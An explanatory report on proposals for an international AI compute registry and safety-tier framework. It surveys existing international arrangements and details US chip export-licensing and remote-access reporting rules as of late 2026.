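# The missing international compute registry and safety-tier framework: whether it is a governance gap and what would close it

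## What would a compute registry and a safety-tier framework record and require?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and the hardware that supplies it. A compute registry is an official record of that hardware or its use, covering who owns the chips, which data centres hold them and what they are used for. A safety-tier framework sorts AI models or facilities into classes, usually by the amount of compute involved, and assigns each class a fixed set of safety and security duties. Researchers and think tanks have proposed international versions of both, but the proposals differ considerably in what companies and states would have to record.

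### Why compute attracts regulators

Developers build AI models out of data, algorithms and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), the best-known case for regulating compute, argues that compute has four useful properties that data and algorithms mostly lack.

Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. One of the paper's examples is an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chips in 2023 and 2024. A cluster of that size draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. Outsiders can locate such data centres and estimate their capacity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity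 of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and capacity that one user occupies is not available to another. Nobody can withhold an algorithm this way once it has been published. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Compute is quantifiable too, since officials can count chips and look up their specifications. Very few firms make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only producers of high-bandwidth memory.

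Sastry and colleagues note that a satellite image can show a large data centre but not which models run inside, and that most large data centres hold general-purpose machines rather than AI supercomputers. An operator could also build a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. A government therefore needs someone to report to it if it is to learn more than the building's outline.

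### Four kinds of register

People use the word "registry" for records that hold quite different things.

| Record | What it contains | What an official could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | The owner and location of each advanced AI chip | Who has the chips, and have any gone missing? |
| Facility register | The operator, location and capacity of each data centre | Where could someone carry out a large training run? |
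| Workload register | What the chips in a data centre were used for | Did someone carry one out? |
| Model registry | The developer, size, training compute and test results of each model | What did the training produce, and who is responsible for it? |

A compute registry records chips, facilities, workloads or any combination of these. A model registry is not a compute registry because it describes models rather than the machinery used to produce them, although it normally includes a compute figure.

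A chip registry records transfers, much like a land register. Sastry and colleagues sketch a version in which chip producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer to a ledger, which auditors use to detect diversion and decide who is liable for it. Each chip would carry a unique identifier, though how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip is an open question. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes starting at production. Manufacturers would report production volumes, specifications and sales to an international body, and inspectors would compare the entries with factory output logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large cloud companies. Both designs handle new chips better than existing ones, which would have to enter the registry through declarations by whoever holds them.

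A facility register would record which sites house a company's chips. Sales records can identify the company that owns a chip, but that company may have dozens of sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures showing that, out of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, analysts could trace 15.7 million to an owning company, but the facilities they had identified housed only 15%. The search for facilities covered only large sites, so a government with legal powers would surely do better. The United States briefly required this kind of reporting. Under Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, companies with large computing clusters had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

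Workload registers have been proposed because most AI developers rent their chips. A record of who owns 20,000 chips and where they are may not identify the customer using them from another country. Cloud providers know how much each customer uses because they bill by the chip-hour. Sastry and colleagues suggest that regulators could require providers to report large users and follow know-your-customer rules, which oblige a supplier to establish who its customer is. Recording what the customer is computing is much harder, because a chip receives only very low-level instructions and the work may contain personal data or trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues therefore treat detailed workload monitoring as a research problem and warn that a crude version could seriously harm privacy.

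McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, set out the fullest design for a model registry. Developers would register a model before releasing it to the public, and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The entry would list the model's size, training data, training compute, general hardware, security measures and the results of any safety tests. Registration is already routine for other products. Chemical suppliers in the EU must register substances they make or import above one tonne a year, and US regulators keep registries of drugs, medical devices and products containing nuclear material. McKernon and colleagues want national registries that can exchange data, rather than one world registry.

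### How to count compute

The unit for a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for companies under the EU's AI Act, gives the standard formula:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds of use

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak performance that it achieves in practice. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, together perform 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that rate, they would take 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or roughly 145 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP, a threshold some lawmakers have chosen.

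A second way to estimate training compute needs no information about hardware. For many large language models, training compute is approximately 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) × the number of tokens (the chunks of text it trains on). The Commission's example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A regulator with both this estimate and the hardware-based one can compare them, and a large mismatch would be a reason to ask questions.

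Neither number is exact. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, and the total also depends on what a developer has to include. Compute used to generate private synthetic training data counts, including for discarded samples, but compute used for safety tests and failed experiments does not. A workload register would therefore show more activity than an honest developer's declaration of training compute, because it would also record the uncounted work.

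The formula also shows how a workload register could help to rule out a forbidden training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls the method "compute accounting": a data centre logs what its chips did, lets others check the log, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours. A site with 20,000 H100s has about 175 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors can confirm what 120 million of them were used for, the remaining 55 million are too few for the run. But at 60% utilisation the same run needs only 46 million, so the site could have hidden it. The assurance therefore depends on the assumed utilisation. It weakens further if several sites can pool their unexplained hours, which is why Scher and Thiergart worry about training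 spread across many data centres.

Officials and analysts measure hardware in other units. US export controls use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) uses a TPP of 21,000 and a limit on memory bandwidth to define which chips exporters may apply to sell to China under case-by-case review.

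Unlike TPP, the EU's rule for training runs counts every operation equally, whatever the bit length of the numbers. If the 20,000 H100s in the example switched to 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 72 days, with no change in their TPP. An international registry that took chip data from export licences and training data from AI laws would have to convert between the two measures.

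Analysts more often count in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, bases the conversion on peak 8-bit operations. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock above 15 million in January 2026. These figures are estimates from earnings reports, analysts and the press, because chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales. In most of the ranges, the high end is about twice the low end. The conversion also leaves out differences in memory and in how fast chips exchange data. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index for running models that takes both into account.

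### The proposed Global Compute Registry

*Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* (Behrens, Janků and colleagues, 2024) makes a fairly concrete proposal for an international registry. It calls for the G7 to back an International Compute Governance Consortium, open to all countries and governed jointly by its members, which would keep a Global Compute Registry. Behrens, Janků and colleagues wrote the paper for Italy's G7 presidency while working at the think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations.

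Any entity with a large computing cluster that is located or operating in a member state would have to report to the registry. Suppose a company in such a state owns 20,000 H100s and rents half of them to a developer abroad. It would report the cluster's location and capacity. It would also report that it had given the developer access and verified the developer's identity, and it would describe the developer's intended type of use, such as training a general-purpose model, and the risks it foresaw. If the company later sold 5,000 of the chips to a buyer in a non-member state, it would report the sale. The registry would publish an annual report on the amount of compute available worldwide and its likely growth.

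This is a facility register with part of a workload register attached. Manufacturers report nothing and no one tracks individual chips, so it is not a chip registry. Behrens and colleagues also give no number for "large-scale" and describe no inspections. An owner who failed to report a cluster would run little risk of discovery, and clusters entirely outside the member states would not appear. Behrens and colleagues recognize the membership problem, saying that coherent international action is impossible without countries such as China.

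### Tiers and verification

Behrens and colleagues put thresholds in a separate assessment protocol rather than in the Global Compute Registry. The protocol would define the amount of compute above which training counts as high-risk. The separation makes sense because a registry records facts, while a tier framework sets requirements based on them. To do that, the framework needs a measure, a threshold and a list of duties for everyone above the threshold.

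The EU already has tiers for models on its market. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed under the AI Act to carry systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks. The Commission describes training compute as an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Tiers could also apply to data centres, for instance by requiring stronger physical security above a certain capacity. For an international framework, several states would have to agree on the same thresholds and duties.

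Governments can adopt a registry or safety tiers without the other. McKernon and colleagues explicitly want a registry with no licences and no mandatory standards. The EU's tiers depend on each developer calculating its own training compute and reporting it. A facility register would give officials an independent list of places where a training run of that size was possible.

Verification means checking a declaration without having to trust whoever made it. A company's form stating that it has 20,000 chips at a site is only a declaration, even after an official copies it into a registry. Inspectors verify it by visiting the site, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Koopmanschap and Barten draw a similar line when they divide international AI agreements into the rules, the institution that enforces them and the technical mechanisms that check compliance. A treaty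 could fully set out the first two and still leave each party unsure whether the other is complying.

### When a missing institution is a governance gap

A governance gap is a decision that authorities need to make but cannot make well, because no existing arrangement supplies the information or the rule. The absence of a register is not enough to show a gap, since many registers that don't exist aren't needed.

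Sastry and colleagues mention a historical case that fits the information half of the definition. During the Cold War, mistaken estimates of Soviet missile strength created political pressure in the United States to build more missiles. Sastry and colleagues fear something similar if countries invest heavily in compute and nobody abroad can tell what it is for. The rules half would apply if two governments knew exactly what a data centre was doing but had no agreed standard for whether it was acceptable.

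The definition can also weaken the case for a registry. Scher and Thiergart, who favour strong verification, concede that international cooperation might be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if the United States kept its lead through strict chip export controls and very good security around its models. The US government could then govern the most advanced development through domestic law. In that case, the lack of an international compute registry would be a governance gap only if the domestic arrangements left some authority, in the United States or elsewhere, unable to make a decision it faced well.

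## Does any international body already keep one?

There is no public sign that any international body keeps a register of AI chips, the data centres that hold them or the training runs that use them. Several arrangements cover part of what such a register would, and six come closest. Those concerned with AI safety collect information on how developers manage risk, but not on how much compute anyone has. Those concerned with hardware count it or control its export without attaching safety duties to it.

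| Arrangement | Who belongs | What members report | Covers compute? | Binding? | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima Process reporting framework | AI developers that volunteer | Answers to a questionnaire on risk management | No | No | No outside audit |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 20 companies | Their own safety frameworks | No | No | No common auditor |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Government testing institutes | Test methods and results | No | No | Members test models, not declarations |
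| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts; all UN member states | The panel writes an annual report | No reporting duty | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | States that ratify it | Steps taken to apply it | No | Yes, for its parties | The parties review each other's reports |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 states | Certain export licences and refusals | In part | No | No |

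### Safety reporting without compute

The Hiroshima Process is the closest thing to an international reporting scheme for AI developers. The G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct in October 2023. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, opened a questionnaire in which developers describe how they apply the code. It published the first 20 sets of answers that April, including those from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

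The questions fall under seven headings, including risk evaluation, information security and incident management. None is for compute, and a company can complete the form without giving its number of chips or the training compute of any model. The answers mostly describe the organisation rather than its individual models, so the collection is not a model registry either. The OECD already has a form, a way to publish the results and companies willing to fill it in, so adding a question about training compute would take little effort. But the answers would be unverified, and a developer that wanted to hide a training run could decline to take part.

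The Seoul commitments come closer to safety tiers. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit in May 2024, and the number later grew to 20. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates signed alongside the main American developers.

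METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. Most of these frameworks use tiers, with stronger safeguards for models that cross a threshold. But each company sets its own thresholds, usually based on dangerous abilities such as helping someone build a biological weapon, so two companies could put identical models in different tiers. Under the commitments, no institution was responsible for collecting the frameworks or judging whether companies followed them.

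Government institutes test some models themselves. Nine countries and the European Commission formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024, and in December 2025 the members gave it the longer name in the table. The founders included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The members run joint testing exercises and compare their methods. An institute can examine a finished model thoroughly without learning where the developer trained it or on how many chips.

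The UN's two bodies, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, have the widest membership and the least specific task. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 and limited them to non-military uses of AI, which would exclude military data centres. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the dialogue gives each of them a voice. The panel could write about the world's compute, but it would have to rely on published estimates because no state or company has to send it data.

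The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty in the table. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, and it opened the convention to non-European countries. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. Each party must then report within two years on how it has applied the convention. Parties must also adopt measures against risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and grade those measures by how severe and how likely the harm is. This is a form of tiering, but each state designs its own, and the tiers are not based on compute. The treaty does not cover national defence.

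### Counting and controlling hardware

The OECD also has a project on measuring compute, separate from the Hiroshima questionnaire. Its working paper *Measuring Domestic Public Cloud Compute Availability for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses cloud companies' public information to count "cloud regions", the clusters of data centres that a provider markets as one location, and to identify which ones rent out AI chips. A government can use this to learn whether its developers can rent AI chips at home, but not how many chips there are. The count also leaves out most of the hardware, including chips that companies keep for their own use. Nothing connects it to the OECD's questionnaire, which covers safety but not compute.

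A small group of computer scientists has published the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers twice a year since 1993, giving each system's site, country and measured speed. It is a facility register of sorts, but no government backs it. Owners enter their machines voluntarily and run a standard benchmark to qualify. Chinese operators have largely stopped entering their newest systems, and most of the big commercial AI clusters have never appeared. This suggests that a voluntary compute registry would have similar gaps once its entries became commercially or strategically sensitive.

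The Wassenaar Arrangement is the only one of the six in which governments exchange official information about hardware. Its 42 members keep common lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, and they tell one another about certain export licences they have granted or refused. The members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Russia. Each member decides for itself whether to allow an export, and changes to the lists need every member's consent.

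Wassenaar's lists include computers above a set performance, which is a kind of compute threshold. But its measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, which weather models and weapons simulations use. Developers train AI models mostly using 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. An H100 performs at most about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, less than a tenth of its 16-bit rate, so the measure leaves out most of the computing power that matters for AI. The United States wrote its AI chip controls in a different unit, TPP, and adopted them outside Wassenaar.

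Wassenaar's membership is a further problem, because neither China nor Taiwan, where TSMC is based, belongs to it. Even complete reporting among the 42 members would cover only exports that need a licence. It would leave out chips that stay in the country where their owners bought them, and it would not show how chips were used after delivery.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and companies signed a declaration that does not mention compute, chips, data centres, registers, tiers or thresholds. The text appears in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

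The signatories do agree to keep a different kind of record. They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their model evaluations in a standard format and create a shared public repository that could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and results. This resembles the test section of the model registry that McKernon and colleagues designed, without the entries for a model's size and training compute. The signatories also want a common framework for evaluating the most advanced ("frontier") models, and they give the institutes' network a role in making results comparable. National authorities still set or recognise the safety standards.

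Developers promise to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. A workload register would make this promise easier to check, because outsiders can hardly judge whether a company has kept it for a training run they don't know about, and the declaration does not oblige anyone to disclose such runs. Support for independent evaluators applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call lacks enforcement. The text supports this criticism, since it sets no deadlines and names no one to monitor the signatories.

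Counts of the signatories differ. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), drawing on the Canadian prime minister's office, lists six states and ten companies, and notes that others can still join. The Dutch government's list has nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies. Neither list includes the United States or China. Google, Amazon and Meta, which are among the largest owners of AI chips, are also missing from both. Microsoft is the only company of that size to have signed.

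### Pax Silica and its cargo records

Pax Silica, a US-led group formed in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, deals with hardware more directly. On 15 November ten of its members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories define two categories to protect: sensitive technologies, including components and manufacturing capabilities, and critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and digital platforms. They also propose five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure hubs, and security and resilience.

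That account describes no register, compute threshold or safety duty for developers. The signatories worry about theft, hostile control and dependence on unreliable suppliers, but hardly about what their own companies might train. The declaration also creates no treaty-like legal obligations, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out, so any concrete measures depend on later decisions.

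The ten would nonetheless be a useful starting group for a chip registry. They include the home countries of all three makers of high-bandwidth memory and two Gulf states that are building large data centres. The main gaps are Taiwan and the Netherlands, the home of ASML. The Netherlands had joined the wider Pax Silica group in June, along with Germany and Argentina, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026).

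Pax Silica also produced the closest thing to a chip registry that any government proposed through an international group in 2026. At the June meeting, US officials announced Pax Pass, a platform to ease the movement of high-value AI supply-chain products. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a second project, the Silicon Highway, for which the State Department invited bids in August. The project would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, verify shipments cryptographically and use AI to pick out risky cargo for inspection. Companies with trusted status would get faster processing. Up to $50 million would fund a pilot beginning in Panama and possible expansion to other countries.

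Suppose a seller ships 1,000 AI chips through a port that uses the system. Customs officers could compare the manifest with the declaration and notice if 200 chips were missing or if the stated buyer looked false. But if the buyer later resold the chips, or rented them to a developer in another country, the system would not record the change unless the chips crossed another participating border. A chip registry like the one Sastry and colleagues sketched would record every later transfer. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm that anyone had won the contract or that work had begun.

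### The UN's call and China's proposal

On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urged governments to create a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks.

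News reports of the two speeches contain no proposal for a compute register or threshold. Common baselines could grow into safety tiers, but governments would first have to decide which systems count as frontier, and training compute is only one possible test. The reported discussion of compute in Barbados was about access. Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips for countries that have few of their own, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Whoever ran such a pool would keep a record of its chips in order to share them out.

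The governments whose participation matters most have not taken up the idea together. The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen four days before Guterres's call. Their joint statement, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, on UN reform, oil products, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons, and does not mention AI. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that President Trump gathered AI executives in September to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation.

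In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its intended seat, and China published an action plan for global AI governance. The plan calls for unified standards for computing power and recommends exploring the management of AI risks by category and level. A shared unit of measurement would remove one practical obstacle to a registry, because export controls and AI laws now measure compute differently. But the plan treats computing power as infrastructure to build and share. It does not ask countries to declare their chips or training runs, and it does not link the risk levels to compute.

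### What exactly is missing

No international body keeps a chip registry, a facility register or a workload register, and there is no public sign that any started building one in 2026. Some governments may exchange such information privately, for example through intelligence channels, but that would not give other countries a record they could consult.

EU law ties safety duties to compute across 27 countries, so the claim that no international agreement does this needs a qualification. The AI Act sets a binding compute threshold, with an authority to enforce it, for any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including American and Chinese developers. The Act covers only models for the EU market, though, and it doesn't give the Commission a list of chips or data centres. No agreement between the EU and the other major AI powers sets a common threshold or duties above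 it.

International bodies also lack the power to check a company's or a state's account of its compute. The Council of Europe's parties will review one another's reports, but those reports concern human rights measures, and the Wassenaar members have no inspectors. Much of the information a register would need already exists in the sales records of chip companies and the licence files of national export-control agencies.

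## What must chip sellers and data centres report to governments?

The United States probably has the fullest government record of where advanced AI chips go, because sellers need its permission to ship them to many countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences and keeps the files confidential. The files come close to a chip registry for some countries but contain almost nothing for others. Data centres report to a wider range of governments, but mostly about energy use and security, under laws that have little to do with AI.

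### How an export licence becomes a record

A server maker selling 2,000 H100s to a data-centre company in Malaysia would start by classifying the product, usually without help from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The US control list has one entry for advanced chips and another for computers that contain them. A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest part of the first entry, and an H100's TPP is about 15,800.

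The seller then checks the destination. Sales to Germany don't need a licence, but sales to China, Russia and much of the Middle East do. Most sales to Malaysia have also needed one since 19 November 2026. US law also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the seller needs a licence even if the servers go straight from Taiwan to Malaysia.

The application lists the buyer, any intermediaries, the final user, and the quantity, value and intended use. BIS shares it with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The seller must check the buyer against lists of restricted companies and look for warning signs, such as a new firm with no history of running data centres. BIS can also send an officer to visit the buyer before it decides or after delivery, but it does this for only some licences.

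If the servers leave from an American port, the exporter files the shipment in a customs database, so officials know what left the country as well as what the licence allowed. A shipment from Taiwan produces no American customs filing, so BIS may know how many chips it approved without knowing how many arrived.

The buyer may later sell the servers. US law calls a sale to another country a reexport and a sale to another Malaysian company an in-country transfer. Either can require a new licence, but the owner has to apply for it. If the owner sells the servers without telling anyone, the BIS file will still list the original buyer as the owner of 2,000 H100s.

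Unlike a chip registry, the licence files record permitted transactions rather than current owners, and they generally count chips instead of identifying each one. They also omit most sales to close allies and the chips that American companies buy for use at home, which make up a large share of the world's total. Other governments have no right to consult the files, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 restricts the disclosure of licence applications.

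### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) once planned to track chips across far more of the world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025 and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced a worldwide licence requirement with exceptions for favoured buyers. It put countries into three tiers. The United States' 18 closest partners in the chip trade, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, could have bought almost freely. BIS would have refused nearly all sales to China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. All other countries, including India and Malaysia, would have had a national cap.

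The standard cap was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, about 1,700 H100s, did not count towards it, and approved data-centre companies had separate limits. To apply the caps, BIS would have had to keep a running total for each of more than 100 countries. These totals would have been the beginnings of an international chip registry, but only the US government could have read it.

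The rule also required licences to export the weights (learned parameters) of certain unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This would have put a compute threshold for models into the same legal framework as the hardware controls.

None of this happened, because BIS announced in May 2025, days before most of the requirements were due to apply, that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and allied governments in the months before the announcement. BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026, including the control on model weights.

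An earlier scheme collected information from data centres instead of counting shipments. In October 2024 BIS began offering "validated end-user" status to foreign AI data centres, which exporters could then supply without a separate licence each time. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), applicants might have to give BIS detailed information about their customers, security and compliance procedures, and the host government would have to give assurances about the technology's safety. BIS does not necessarily get a customer list when it licenses an ordinary shipment. The scheme was voluntary, so operators willing to wait for individual licences could stay out of it.

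Dropping the Diffusion Rule also created some confusion about Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the decision left an opening to sell advanced chips to these subsidiaries, and that the Commerce Department issued guidance to close it about a year later. It was unclear how many chips had been sold this way in the meantime. BIS may have had a better idea than the press, but companies do not file applications for sales they believe need no licence. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using the chips they already had.

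### Selling H200s to China

In January 2026 BIS opened a route for selling some AI chips to China, with much heavier reporting requirements than an ordinary licence. The policy covers chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. BIS used to presume it would refuse these sales, but now decides case by case. It expected about 100 more applications a year as a result.

Total exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to US customers since its launch. If a company has sold 300,000 H200s at home, it can send at most 150,000 to China. To show it is within the cap, the applicant must give BIS its domestic sales figure for the product, which BIS would not normally learn through export licensing.

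The applicant must also find out who will use the chips, and describe the Chinese buyer's know-your-customer procedures and physical security to BIS. If the buyer intends to rent the chips out, the applicant must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other named countries, or whose ultimate parent company is in one of them. Military and intelligence users are not allowed access. A cloud provider needs BIS's agreement to pass on the weights of a model trained on the chips to a user the application did not disclose.

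This is part of what a workload register would contain. It identifies some of the customers and restricts what may happen to the models they produce, but it does not record how many chip-hours each customer uses or the size of any training run. The list also describes intentions at the time of the application. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but the rule sets no schedule for inspections in China.

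The checks before shipment are stricter. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample from every shipment and confirm that the chips perform as the application states. The laboratory must have no financial interest in the seller or the buyer. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first. BIS can therefore be fairly confident about which chips a Chinese buyer received, but much less confident about how the buyer used them.

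### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent them. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer received no controlled hardware or software.

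The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this business by controlling the chips rather than the rental itself. Under this interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November, a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by deliberately not asking.

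A company's nationality depends on where it and its ultimate parent are headquartered. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese internet company counts as Chinese even if all its staff and servers are in Singapore. Indirect access also counts, so if a Thai cloud provider rents chips from a German data centre and passes them on to a Chinese developer, the German operator must also consider the developer. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must all check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

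"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The threshold works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

760 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation

10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 380 days

A Chinese developer that rented just under the threshold would need over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit arithmetic, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 190 days.

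The threshold applies to the compute a data centre makes available to Chinese and other restricted companies, not its total compute. A data centre with 20,000 H100s that rents 700 of them to a Chinese customer therefore stays below it. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, calls the threshold low and says it covers almost any AI data centre. That would be right if the threshold applied to total size, since 760 H100s would be only a small part of a modern AI site.

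A developer might try to stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips from each of several operators. The rule counts data centres together if they are "linked", which Morrison Foerster explain as networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites that each provide 500 H100s to a Chinese company therefore exceed the threshold together only if they are linked. Five unconnected sites with 700 H100s each could in theory supply enough compute for the 10^25 FLOP run in under three months. Connecting them closely enough to train one model might make them linked, but an operator that knew about only its own 700 chips would have trouble noticing.

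### What BIS will receive under the new rule

The rule requires a new licence when chips already abroad are put to a different use. Suppose a data centre bought 2,000 H100s for a Japanese customer in 2025 and wants to rent them to a Chinese customer in 2027. It would need a licence even though the chips hadn't moved, and even if it had bought them second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter. This closes one gap in ordinary licensing, which records the use the first buyer planned, but only if the data centre reports the change.

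Operators that already provided significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one may face "future export restrictions". The applications should give BIS its first systematic data on how much American hardware Chinese companies rent abroad, though operators could instead end the contracts or continue without applying.

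There is an exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) reports that the chips must be used only for this purpose and that reporting requirements apply. A company therefore has to tell BIS more about its workload than ordinary chip licensing requires. The company's account would be hard to check from outside, because the same chips could rank videos in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon without changing location or owner.

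The rule also requires a separate licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will divert them. This requirement applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States do not need the licence if the seller reports the transaction.

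The amount of information that reaches BIS now varies a good deal with the country and the customer:

| Transaction | Licence needed? | What BIS receives |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company buys 500 H100s for local customers | Yes | A licence application |
| An American company buys 5,000 H100s for its data centre in Malaysia | No | A report from the seller |
| A German company buys 5,000 H100s for European customers | No | No application |
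| The German company rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company's subsidiary | Yes | A licence application |
| It rents the 1,000 for recommender systems only | No | A report on the exempt use |
| It rents 700 of them to the subsidiary for any commercial purpose | No | No application |

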